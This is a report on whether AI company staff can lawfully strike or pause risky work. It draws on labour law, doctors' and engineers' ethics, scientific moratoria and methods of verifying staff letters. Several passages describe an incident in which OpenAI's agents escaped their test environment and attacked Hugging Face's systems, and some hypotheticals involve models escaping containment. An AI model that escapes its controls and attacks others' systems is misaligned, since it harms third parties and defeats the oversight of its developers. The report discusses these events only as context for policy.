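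British law has no such exclusion. For trade disputes, it counts anyone the employer employs as a worker, so a head of research in London can strike along with everyone else.

### Research strikes

A research strike does less harm than a full one because safety testing and other work continue. But in the United States, the strikers would probably lose their legal protection because that work continues.

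American courts and the labour board treat a strike as all or nothing. In a 1946 case, employees of the mail-order retailer Montgomery Ward stayed at work but refused to process orders from a part of the company where colleagues were on strike. A federal appeals court held that they could walk out, but they couldn't accept wages and choose which tasks to do. The board has applied the same reasoning to slowdowns and to repeated short stoppages. A researcher who runs safety tests but refuses to work on the training code is doing much the same as the Montgomery Ward staff.

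American law gives striking researchers a reason to stop safety testing along with their other work. If they stop everything, the company can't fire them for striking, assuming their purpose is protected. It can still hire permanent replacements under a 1938 Supreme Court decision, *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, unless the strikers are protesting its breaches of labour law. Strikers who want testing to continue could ask the company to agree in advance that certain staff will keep working. If it refuses, it is partly responsible for any gap in testing.

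In Britain, a union can call a research strike if it has a trade dispute and members have voted for the right kind of action. Staff who refuse only part of their work risk losing all their pay. In the late 1980s, a housing officer in the London borough of Tower Hamlets refused for about five weeks to answer councillors' enquiries, a small part of his job, but did the rest of his work. The council had warned that it wouldn't pay for partial work, and the Court of Appeal allowed it to withhold his whole salary for the period.

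### The Nimbus dismissals

The Google workers who held sit-ins in April 2024 over Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel, had two legal problems. They were protesting about a customer, so they needed to show some link to their own interests as employees. They also occupied offices for hours, until police arrested nine of them. The US Supreme Court held in 1939 that workers who seize an employer's premises lose legal protection, though the National Labor Relations Board has since been more lenient with short, peaceful stoppages inside a building.

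Google's case is weaker against any of the dismissed workers who never entered the offices. If it fired them for supporting the protest or helping to organise it, it could rely only on the argument about purpose.

The workers' complaint to the labour board still has no publicly reported outcome, so neither side has a precedent. In practice this favours the company, because the workers have been out of their jobs for more than two years.

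### Refusing dangerous work

In the United States, safety offers only a narrow way around these limits. Under a 1947 statute, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment aren't on strike. This rule matters most to workers whose union has promised not to strike.

In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), miners in Pennsylvania walked out after their company brought back foremen who had falsified records of the airflow underground. Their contract required disputes to go to arbitration. The Supreme Court held that an honest fear didn't release them from that duty without "ascertainable, objective evidence" of abnormal danger. AI staff now have some objective evidence, because OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. But the danger also has to be where they work, and a model that might attack a hospital's computers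 in another state doesn't make a San Francisco office abnormally dangerous.

British law is more promising for individuals. An employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger that the employee reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" included the public. An engineer who refused to restart agents that were attacking another company's systems could make a similar argument. An engineer who feared what a model might do in two years would struggle to show a reasonable belief that the danger was imminent.

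### Striking in support of others

Staff at several AI companies might want to strike together, but in Britain it is unlawful to strike in sympathy with people who work for a different employer, according to the government's guidance *Taking part in industrial action and strikes*. Anthropic's London staff therefore couldn't lawfully strike to help DeepMind's staff win a dispute with Google. Anthropic's staff could make the same demand of Anthropic, hold their own ballot and strike on the same day, because they would then have their own trade dispute.

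American law bars unions from pressuring a neutral company to influence someone else, even for a political cause. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, told its members not to handle Soviet cargo. The union wanted nothing from the importers or shipping companies, which had no power over the Soviet army. Allied International, which imported Soviet wood, lost much of its business and sued. The Supreme Court unanimously held the boycott unlawful in *ILA v. Allied International* (1982).

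AI staff who object to what their own employer builds are in a better position than the dockworkers, because their employer isn't neutral. But Google's lawyers would certainly argue that a union striking to make Google drop a customer was doing what the dockworkers did, which was to tell an employer whose business to refuse.

### The international standard

The International Labour Organization's supervisory bodies would allow more than either country does. They hold that unions should be able to strike to protest a government's economic and social policies, even though no employer can settle such a dispute, and to strike in sympathy with other workers if the original strike is lawful. They accept that a government may withhold protection from purely political strikes.

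A one-day strike calling for a law on testing AI models could arguably meet that standard, at least if staff linked it to working life. A strike against the war in Gaza or Iran looks more like a purely political strike. British strikers couldn't rely on the standard in court against the 1992 Act, but they could fairly cite it against the claim that an unlawful protest strike must also be illegitimate.

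### One demand worded two ways

Suppose staff think a planned training run is unsafe because nobody outside the company has checked whether the model can escape its test environment. They could put either of these demands to managers:

- **About the product:** "The company must not start the training run until outside evaluators have checked it."
- **About the work:** "No employee has to work on the training run until outside evaluators have checked it, and nobody who declines will lose pay or position."

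In Britain, a strike for the product demand would probably be unlawful, because that demand is mainly about what the company makes. A strike for the work demand has a good chance of being lawful, because it is about what staff must do and how the company treats them if they refuse. The union would need to word the demand the same way on the ballot paper, in its letters and in interviews. In the United States, too, the work demand is closer to the employees' own conditions than the product demand is, but strikers would be safer stopping all their work than stopping only the training.

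Staff could add demands that are more clearly about employment. After the Hugging Face attack, they might ask the company to pay their legal costs if a model they trained breaks into someone else's systems, or to promise not to discipline anyone who reports a failed safety test.

Staff gain less from the work demand if the company can find volunteers, because the training run then goes ahead without the objectors. But if only eight engineers can do the work and all eight decline, the run stops, just as it would if the company met the product demand. A judge might then suspect that stopping the run was their aim. The engineers should decide before the ballot whether they would return to their other duties if the company found replacements, because the company's lawyers are sure to ask.

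## How do doctors, engineers and scientists justify stopping work?

Labour law mostly protects people who stop work over their own jobs. Doctors, engineers and scientists have sometimes stopped work on the grounds that they owe a duty to the public as well as to whoever pays them. AI researchers who object to a training run tend to argue the same way. But the argument may depend on conditions that doctors and some engineers meet and AI researchers do not, such as holding licences, answering to bodies that can discipline them, and being able to show who belongs to the profession.

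### What doctors' associations allow

A duty to patients is an awkward basis for a strike, because it is also the best reason not to hold one.

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, accepts strikes under certain conditions. Its *Statement on the Ethical Implications of Collective Action by Physicians* (2012, reaffirmed 2022) allows doctors to protest, and even to resign together, to improve their working conditions or keep the health system safe. The WMA reasons that doctors have a responsibility to improve the system as well as to treat individual patients. It says they should use demonstrations, lobbying and negotiation rather than strikes whenever possible. If they do strike, it expects the national association to ensure that emergency and essential services continue throughout, and to keep telling the public what the strikers want and which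 services they have cut.

The American Medical Association (AMA) is much stricter. Its ethics opinion, *Political Action by Physicians* (2022), rejects strikes as a bargaining tactic because they can delay or interrupt care. In rare circumstances, a doctor may briefly limit their own availability to draw attention to a problem with patient care. The opinion has no separate rule on emergency cover during a strike, since it requires doctors not to compromise any patient's care. It also says doctors should avoid forming unions with workers who don't put patients first, and shouldn't punish colleagues who stay out of a protest.

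The AMA's ethics council tried to loosen this rule in June 2026. Its draft would have let doctors take disruptive action after milder methods had failed, as long as patient care didn't suffer. It would still have prohibited strikes that could directly compromise care. AMA delegates sent the draft back after complaints that some of its wording was too broad, so the existing rule remains in force.

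Both associations start from the duty to patients, but they differ on how much future patients count. A doctor who strikes over dangerous understaffing may delay treatment for people this week and improve it for people next year. The WMA lets doctors weigh that future benefit against the delay, while the AMA gives nearly all the weight to people who need care now. The AMA's position is hard to fault if nobody can cover for the strikers, but it looks too strict if other doctors can, because it does little to protect next year's patients.

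### Emergency cover in England

The British Medical Association (BMA) is a trade union as well as a professional association. When it calls a strike by resident doctors, who are qualified doctors still in training, they stop all work, including in emergency departments. Senior doctors take over the urgent work, and hospitals are supposed to postpone less urgent treatment so that senior doctors are available, according to the BMA's *Resident doctors guide to industrial action in England* (2025).

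Sometimes that cover fails. A hospital can then ask for some strikers to come back for a limited time, an arrangement known as a derogation. NHS England's *Patient safety mitigation process ahead of industrial action* (2025), a letter from the body that runs the health service, describes how it works:

1. The hospital waits until the strike has started and there is an actual risk to safety. It can't book strikers in advance.
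2. Doctors in charge locally try to solve the problem, going up from the head of the service to the hospital's medical director and then the region's.
3. If they can't agree, a national team looks at the request and may take it to the BMA.
4. Once the BMA approves, the hospital contacts the strikers.

After a mass casualty event, the hospital can call strikers directly and inform the BMA at the same time.

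*Derogation requests during industrial action* (Dolphin and Runswick, 2025) told hospitals that the BMA would refuse any request for striking doctors to return to work if the hospital was still doing non-emergency work or hadn't tried to pay other doctors to cover. These conditions are reasonable, because otherwise a hospital could run a full list of hip operations, find itself short of doctors in the emergency department, and use the shortage to break the strike. In November 2025, NHS England was urging hospitals to keep up more than 95% of their planned work.

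The union decides whether striking doctors can return to work when hospitals need them, which is a weakness because it has an interest in the strike causing disruption and its officials aren't treating the patients. Healthcare Management's *Row erupts over BMA derogation refusals* reports a dispute over 18 such requests that weren't granted. Critics said that refusing or delaying them questioned the integrity of senior clinicians and put patients at risk. The BMA rejected a claim that it would have granted nine of them if the hospitals had offered strikers very high pay, and said that doctors who return get no extra money. Giving the decision to an independent doctor whom both sides chose and trusted would serve patients better than leaving it to either side.

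### How many doctors voted to strike

Resident doctors in England have held two recent strike ballots and a referendum that ended their dispute. The figures come from three BMA announcements: *Resident doctors in England urge Health Secretary to negotiate* (2025), *Resident doctors in England vote for six months more industrial action* (2026) and *Resident doctors in England vote to accept pay and jobs offer* (2026).

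| Vote | Entitled to vote | Turnout | Yes, of those who voted | Yes, of those entitled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, July 2025 | 53,766 | 55.3% | 90% | 49.8% |
| Strike, February 2026 | 54,432 | 52.5% | 93% | 49.0% |
| Accept the government's offer, June 2026 | about 57,500 | 57.3% | 52.9% | 30% |

Wes Streeting, then the health secretary, complained in *BMA resident doctor ballot outcome* (2025) that most of the union's resident doctors had not voted to strike. He was right by a fraction of a percentage point. Sky News' *Resident doctors vote to continue industrial action for another six months* (2026) reported the same of the second ballot, and that the yes votes came from about a third of England's 81,000 resident doctors, a total that includes many who aren't in the union. But it would be a stretch to call the profession divided, since only 1,885 people, about 3.5% of those entitled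 to vote, voted no in February.

In the February ballot, opponents of the strike helped to make it lawful by voting. The union needed 27,216 people to vote, half of those entitled to, and 28,598 did. If 1,383 of the people who voted no had not voted, the ballot would have failed.

Ending the resident doctors' strikes took far fewer votes than starting them, and the referendum was close. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Resident doctors agree deal with Government to end strikes* (2026) reports 21 strike days from July 2025 to the settlement, each costing the health service about £50 million.

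### Do patients die when doctors strike?

The best-known attempt to measure whether strikes change patients' risk of death is a meta-analysis. *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022) pools the results of 17 studies that compared deaths during a strike with deaths at other times. Fourteen of the studies covered deaths in hospital, with about 770,000 admissions during strikes and a million at other times. Patients admitted during strikes were 9% less likely to die than patients admitted at other times, but the confidence interval runs from 37% less likely to 31% more likely.

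This evidence doesn't prove that strikes are safe. Essex and colleagues rate its certainty as very low, partly because the strikes varied so much. They lasted from one day to 250, and some barely interrupted care. During a one-day strike in England in 2012, more than 90% of hospitals in the London area worked normally. But a study of 50 nurses' strikes in New York State found that deaths in hospital rose by about 18%.

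Counting deaths inside a hospital can also mislead, because a strike changes who gets admitted. When health workers in Mombasa, Kenya, struck for 14 days in 2014, deaths at the county's main hospital fell by 37.5%, but attendance fell by 67.2%, so deaths per patient nearly doubled (0.625 ÷ 0.328 is about 1.9). The patients who still came may have been sicker, or their care may have been worse. The hospital's count also excluded people who stayed at home and died there. Three studies counted deaths in a whole population, in Los Angeles, Jerusalem and Croatia, and none found a significant increase it could attribute to the strike.

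When strikes do little damage, it is probably because someone else does the urgent work. During a five-day strike by junior doctors at one New Zealand hospital, senior doctors saw every emergency patient, and deaths in the department didn't change. Strikes mostly affect patients who can wait. In the 2012 English strike, planned admissions fell by 12.8% but emergency admissions by only 2.4%, according to *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024*.

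A much harsher test came in February 2024, when more than 90% of South Korea's trainee doctors resigned together. *The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital on Jeju island that lost 67 of its 68 residents and all 16 interns. The hospital admitted about nine fewer patients a day, and the share who died in hospital didn't change significantly over six months.

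But that was one hospital, and the walkout lasted until August 2025. *The physician strike in South Korea was associated with higher mortality* (Xiang and Pan, 2026) summarises a later study that did find significantly more deaths. A Korean lawmaker's office estimated 3,136 excess deaths in the first six months (*3,136 Patients Who Died Without Receiving Timely Treatment*, Asia Business Daily). The office compared death rates among hospital patients with those of earlier years, so its estimate may partly reflect hospitals turning away people who were less ill. Even so, England's short strikes, during which senior doctors stood in, are a poor guide to what happens when nearly all of a country's trainees leave for a year and a half.

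A profession's duty to the public doesn't guarantee that its members strike for the public's benefit. The Korean doctors' aim is as troubling as the deaths. They were protesting against a plan to admit 2,000 more medical students a year, in a country with fewer doctors per person than any other in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They argued that badly designed fees caused the shortage of doctors in essential fields. That may be true, but their strike is still a clear example of Hayek's complaint that unions raise their members' wages by keeping other people out. The WMA nonetheless defended the Korean doctors' right to take collective action, in a statement that Medigate News printed.

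### What engineers must do when a project is dangerous

Unlike doctors' codes, engineers' codes sometimes require a person to stop work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, makes public safety the engineer's paramount duty. Under its code, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. This could happen if a client refuses to pay for the thicker steel that an engineer says a bridge needs. The engineer must not sign or seal plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the client insists, the engineer must report it and withdraw from the project.

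The other two main codes are less strict about withdrawing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) requires its members to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment, but doesn't tell them to leave the project. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, is the most relevant to AI staff. Members must report signs of risk in a system, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The code also warns that careless reports can do harm. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must keep reassessing it or not deploy it. Their own ethical judgement should be the final guide in deciding whether to take on an assignment.

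A researcher whose managers want to release a model that escaped from its test environment could cite any of these codes to justify refusing to help, but none of them gives a group of researchers authority to shut the project down. The codes deal with an individual's own work and don't cover how colleagues might stop together or who could speak for them. In the 1990s the NSPE's code still barred engineers from strikes, picket lines and "other collective coercive action", a rule the society later dropped.

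The society's ethics board once considered a group of engineers, in a 1965 case, who believed that their company's product was unsafe. The board concluded that they were justified in refusing to work on it for as long as they believed this, but warned that they would probably lose their jobs. It treated them as individuals who each had the same good reason to refuse. Employees who stop work and describe themselves only as "120 employees" are in the same position.

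Professionals can fulfil their individual duties and still fail to prevent harm. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, told their managers, as the codes require, that the rubber seals might fail in cold weather and advised against launching. The managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next day. The engineers could not have stopped the launch by refusing to work, because by then the company needed only a manager's signature.

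### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists have no comparable code, and most have no licence, but they have stopped whole lines of research, most famously in genetics.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a relative of human gut bacteria. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and Berg put the experiment off after colleagues objected. At a conference in 1973, scientists who heard about the new methods voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the dangers. They also voted, by 48 to 42, to make the letter public.

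The academy asked Berg to form a committee, and in July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking biologists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique, so they were asking others to put off work they wanted to do themselves.

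Nobody voted on the moratorium or had power to enforce it, but biologists everywhere seem to have observed it for the seven months it lasted. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The rules required more secure laboratories for experiments that looked more dangerous, and kept the most dangerous ones on hold. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at the meeting for dropping the restrictions. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, turned the rules into formal guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

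Scientists often remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility, but critics at the time objected to who took part. A few lawyers attended and journalists could listen, but the scientists made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. *CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) argues that this let experts define the problem as a technical one that they could then solve.

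Part of this criticism is hard to answer. Biologists knew better than anyone how likely a modified bacterium was to survive outside the laboratory, but that didn't qualify them to decide how much risk the people living nearby should accept. Still, Kennedy blamed the scientists equally for imposing the moratorium and for lifting it, and lifting it was more serious. The eleven signers who asked for a pause in July 1974 left every option open, including for the public. The Asilomar meeting took a risk on other people's behalf in February 1975 when it decided that the work could go on, so outsiders had a much stronger claim to be consulted about that decision than about the pause.

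Laypeople showed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that they could judge whether risky research should go ahead. In 1976 the city council heard that Harvard planned a secure laboratory for recombinant DNA research. It imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up a board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months, and early in 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. This was close to what the biologists wanted, but now people who would have to live with the risk had agreed to it.

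### Physicists who refused "Star Wars" money

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Many physicists thought the shield couldn't work and would speed up the arms race. In 1985 groups at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme.

By May 1986 about 3,700 professors and 2,800 graduate students and other researchers had signed. The most useful thing the organisers did was to count signatures by department as well. In the country's top twenty physics departments, 57% of professors had signed. The total of 6,500 is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many scientists could have signed. But universities publish the names of their professors, so anyone could see that a majority had signed and in which departments.

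The signers had a good answer to the charge that they were trying to make defence policy: they were refusing to do the research themselves, and Congress remained free to fund it. They also had a reason to refuse publicly. An official in the programme had said that the participation of well-known universities would help sell it to Congress, so a professor who took the money was lending the programme some credibility as well as doing the work.

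The pledge had no end date, and nobody formally called it off. It didn't leave the programme short of researchers, since the office that awarded the grants received thousands of proposals. The government gave up on the original shield and renamed the programme in 1993, much more because of the end of the Cold War than because of the pledge. But the physicists did make it difficult for anyone to claim that science was behind the project.

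Critics could point out that signing required little sacrifice. A professor who studied distant galaxies was never going to apply for missile defence money, and one with tenure lost nothing by turning it down. A count of only those who had given up a grant they could realistically have won would have been smaller but more impressive.

### The pause on bird flu research

News emerged in late 2011 that two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. An American advisory board recommended that the journals planning to publish the work leave out the details.

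On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. They signed for themselves, and they included the heads of most of the laboratories able to do the experiments. They wanted to give governments and other organisations time to discuss the risks, and researchers time to explain the benefits. Sixty days was far too short, and the pause lasted a year, during which the advisory board changed its mind and both papers were published in full.

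In January 2013 the researchers announced that they would resume work in countries that had settled their safety rules. Colleagues in the United States had to wait until the government finished its rules the following month. This was an improvement on Asilomar, because the scientists left at least some of the decision to public authorities. But most of them had a stake in whether the work resumed. They had called the pause while their field was under attack, and they also announced that it had served its purpose.

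The scientists' voluntary pause gave time for debate but did not settle the matter. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the US government stopped funding a wider range of experiments that might make flu and some other viruses more dangerous. It kept that pause in place for three years. Government action was needed to keep the work stopped when researchers wanted to carry on.

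### Can AI researchers borrow these arguments?

A licensing requirement makes one person's refusal harder to bypass. Where the law requires a licensed engineer to seal the plans, a client whose engineer refuses has to find another licensed engineer, who is bound by the same rules. An AI company whose employee refuses a task can give it to a colleague. American examiners introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

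A licence also gives the public some power over a professional who stops work. During the English junior doctors' strikes of 2016, the General Medical Council, which can revoke a doctor's right to practise, warned that patients would suffer and urged the doctors to call off the action. The Korean government moved to suspend the licences of trainee doctors who had walked out. Regulators can abuse this power, and a government that is also the employer has a strong motive to. But the same power means that a doctor who abandons someone in an emergency may never practise again. AI researchers, however sincere, can't offer the public a comparable assurance. If they walk away from a model that is attacking other people's systems, the worst they face from their profession is a bad reputation.

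Self-regulation gives professionals a standard that existed before the dispute. An engineer who refuses to seal a drawing can point to the building code, and doesn't have to persuade the client that the bridge will fall down. AI staff can do something similar if their company has published a specific enough safety commitment. A manager can check the claim "We promised outside testing before training, and there hasn't been any", but not "This model feels too dangerous". The ACM's code is less help, because nobody has to join the ACM to work on AI, and an expelled member can carry on as before. The professions are also an imperfect model, because they have sometimes used their standards to protect themselves, and courts have struck down professional rules that kept members' fees high.

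The lack of a known membership matters most when researchers claim to speak for their field. The BMA can report that 26,696 of the 54,432 resident doctors entitled to vote in its February ballot were prepared to strike. No one can calculate a similar share for the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, because there is no register of AI researchers and no agreement on who would be on it. It is unclear, for example, whether it would include someone who keeps the data centre running, or a professor who advises a company one day a week. Staff at a single company can use the payroll as their list, and a union can count its own members. Staff could therefore establish that they speak for most of the researchers at their company, but no one can currently establish that they speak for most AI researchers.

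The physicists and biologists had no licences either, so lacking one doesn't by itself make a stop illegitimate. But they controlled their own research. Berg could cancel an experiment without asking a manager, and a physics professor who turned down SDI money kept a university salary. An employee who refuses to work on a training run is disobeying an instruction, and the company may go ahead without them. In this respect Berg's nearest equivalent in AI is Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, who can halt their own company's work and ask others to do the same. Even they would find this harder than he did, because few laboratories could do the 1974 experiments, most depended on public money, and a seven-month delay didn't threaten to put any of them out of business.

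AI researchers can therefore use only some of these arguments. They can refuse their own part in the work, as the physicists did, and publish how many of their colleagues have joined them. They can report a danger and withdraw if managers overrule them, as the NSPE's code requires of licensed engineers. But they can't claim a profession's authority to decide for the public, and Asilomar suggests that even an established field has less of that authority than its members think.

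They can also copy the doctors' practice of covering emergencies, which doesn't require a licence. Suppose a model escapes from its test environment again during a research strike, and the company asks five strikers to come back and help contain it. The BMA's conditions adapt easily to this case. The strikers should return if the company has already assigned everyone else who can help, and has stopped training other models to free those people. A company that wants strikers back for an emergency while it carries on with the next training run is like a hospital that asks for its striking doctors back while it keeps doing hip operations. The strikers should agree these terms with the company before they stop work, and name someone independent of both sides to rule on any request within an hour.

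## How can support be verified when signers fear reprisals?

Staff at a single AI company could show that most of them support a stoppage, because the payroll lists everyone whose support would count. But managers hold the payroll, and they could use a list of people willing to stop work to decide whom to watch.

AI staff have feared reprisals for years. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking the companies to let staff speak openly about risks. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they wrote (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). DeepMind has since told staff that it won't enforce its lifetime ban on disparagement against former employees, and has changed the contracts of new recruits, according to Clubic, a French technology site. Existing employees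 want the clause removed from their own contracts too, because they could rely on its removal in court.

### What a sceptic needs to check

Anyone who doubts a claim of support will want to know five things:

- whether the signers exist. An open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI training briefly carried the name of Xi Jinping, China's president, because anyone could fill in the form.
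- whether they are eligible, which for a strike means that they do work they could refuse.
- whether each of them counts only once.
- whether anybody pressed them to sign, or not to sign.
- what share of the eligible staff they are. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee (2026), so 1,000 signatures there would be about half of one per cent. At a company of 1,200 they would be a large majority.

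No method settles all five without exposing something to someone.

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot with an independent scrutineer | All five, if the scrutineer has a full list of voters | The totals, and in a small group perhaps individual votes |
| Union membership cards | Who has joined and, with a staff list, what share they are | Names to the union and to whoever checks the cards |
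| Letter with names | That the signers are real and work where they claim to | Signers to everyone, and non-signers by elimination |
| Letter with anonymous but checked signers | The same, if readers trust the organisers | Names to the organisers |
| Independent survey | Roughly how many people agree, disagree or don't know | Very little, if the pollster protects the answers |
| Cryptographic proof of employment | That each signer controls a company account | Nothing to readers, though the company may find traces |

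A secret ballot is the best of these methods, and British law requires one before a strike. It protects voters from managers and colleagues, because nobody can see how they voted. Voting by phone weakens that protection a little, since a colleague can look over a voter's shoulder. A unanimous result removes it altogether. If all eight engineers who run a training cluster vote yes and the scrutineer publishes their result separately, managers know how each of them voted. The scrutineer should combine the votes of small groups with those of larger ones before announcing any results.

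Membership cards are more open to social pressure than ballots, because a colleague often asks for the signature in person and it's awkward to refuse. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the US Supreme Court accepted that cards can sometimes prove majority support but considered a secret election more reliable. British practice offers a good way to check signers against the payroll. When a union applies for recognition, an official of the Central Arbitration Committee can compare its membership list with the employer's staff list in confidence and report only the totals, so neither side sees the other's list. An AI company and the organisers of a letter could have an accountant they both trusted do the same.

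Organisers who only want to confirm that a signer is real can do so with little effort. *Sign the Declaration*, the signing page for a public statement called the Leiden Declaration, lets researchers verify themselves through a single-use emailed link that is valid for 20 minutes, or through an account with ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent identity numbers. The organisers don't store email addresses for signers who use ORCID. But researchers can enter their own employers on ORCID, so an ORCID account is weaker evidence of a job than a company email address.

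An independent survey can count opponents, whom a letter leaves out. Its main problem is people who don't reply. If a pollster picks 300 of a company's 1,000 staff at random and all of them answer, with 60% in favour of a stoppage, support in the whole company is very probably between 55% and 65%. If only 120 of the 300 reply, and 72 of those are in favour, the result is still 60%. But support among the 300 could be as low as 24%, if everyone who didn't reply is opposed, or as high as 84%, if they are all in favour. Frightened staff may well be among those who don't reply.

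### Proving employment without giving a name

Cryptography can, in principle, let people prove that they work somewhere without telling anyone who they are, including the organisers. One version works like this:

1. A company's mail server attaches a digital signature to the emails it sends, so that recipients can confirm where they came from.
2. An employee feeds one of these emails into a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that shows the employee has an email with a valid company signature but doesn't reveal the email or the address.
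3. Anyone can check the proof against a key that the company publishes.
4. The program also produces a code from the employee's account. Someone who signs twice produces the same code twice, and the organisers drop the duplicate.

The code is the hardest part to design. If the program calculates each signer's code from their email address alone, the company can run the same calculation on every address in its directory and look for matches. A safer program also uses a secret that only the employee knows. But someone then has to make sure that each employee registers only one secret, so the signers must either trust that person or find another way to enforce the limit.

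Contractors and interns may also have company email accounts, and a company that wanted to discredit a letter could create a few hundred more. The proof can't show whether anyone pressured the signers, and it gives no headcount. For most staff letters, using a trusted outsider with a list would be simpler and prove more.

### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave, November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday about 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. By that evening more than 700, over 90% of the staff, had signed. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

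The letter does well on most of the five points. Its signers gave their names and would have to carry out the threat themselves, and outsiders knew roughly how many people worked there.

The letter is weak evidence that staff supported it freely. The risk lay in not signing, rather than in signing as people usually worry, because the letter backed Altman, who was likely to be running the company the following week. So many people signed that anyone with a staff list could work out which few dozen hadn't. Business Insider reported that December that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and that few wanted to work for Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, said in 2024 that staff had been afraid to go against him, but she was defending the board's decision, so her account isn't neutral. Staff also had money at stake, because they were expecting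 to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Pressure probably can't explain 700 signatures, so the letter is still good evidence that most staff wanted Altman back. It is weaker evidence that 700 people would have left. The signers wrote only that they might resign, and Microsoft had promised all of them jobs.

### Surveillance and autonomous weapons, early 2026

In early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. Lee counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI on a Friday in late February. The total soon passed 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*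 later reported nearly a thousand.

The organisers came from outside Google and OpenAI, so they had no manager at either company to fear, but signers had to trust strangers with their identities. The organisers checked that each signer worked where they claimed to, then let the signer choose whether to be named publicly. About half were named when Engadget counted. Readers could look up those signers but had to take the organisers' word for the rest, so a sceptic could fairly treat the number of named signers as the minimum level of support.

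It is somewhat unclear who was eligible to sign. Lee reports that the organisers invited former employees as well as current ones, while Engadget describes every signer as a current employee. The difference hardly matters for a letter about ethics, but it would matter a great deal if someone used the total to predict a strike, since former employees cannot take part in one.

Even if all thousand signers had worked at Google, they would have been about 0.5% of its staff. But most Google employees don't work on AI models, and the signers' share of those who do could have been many times higher. To find out, the organisers would have had to count signers by department, as the physicists who refused missile defence money did in the 1980s.

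### What the July 2026 letter asked for

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* made one request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." that are "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that competition makes every company and country reluctant to slow down alone, and that society may one day need the option to buy time.

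The letter had 1,134 signers on 28 July, the day it appeared, and 1,224 a day later, when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Fortune (2026) later reported more than 1,300. Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

People signed *Pacing the Frontier* with a company email address or sent proof of employment, such as the staff badge photo the organisers suggested, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (Huxiu, 2026). A copy of the list from the first day has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones (24%). Not all of the names can be checked, either. An OpenAI employee known online as roon signed under a real name, but the organisers decided to print "Roon" instead.

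Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, estimated the share of staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July, using headcounts from the networking site LinkedIn:

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

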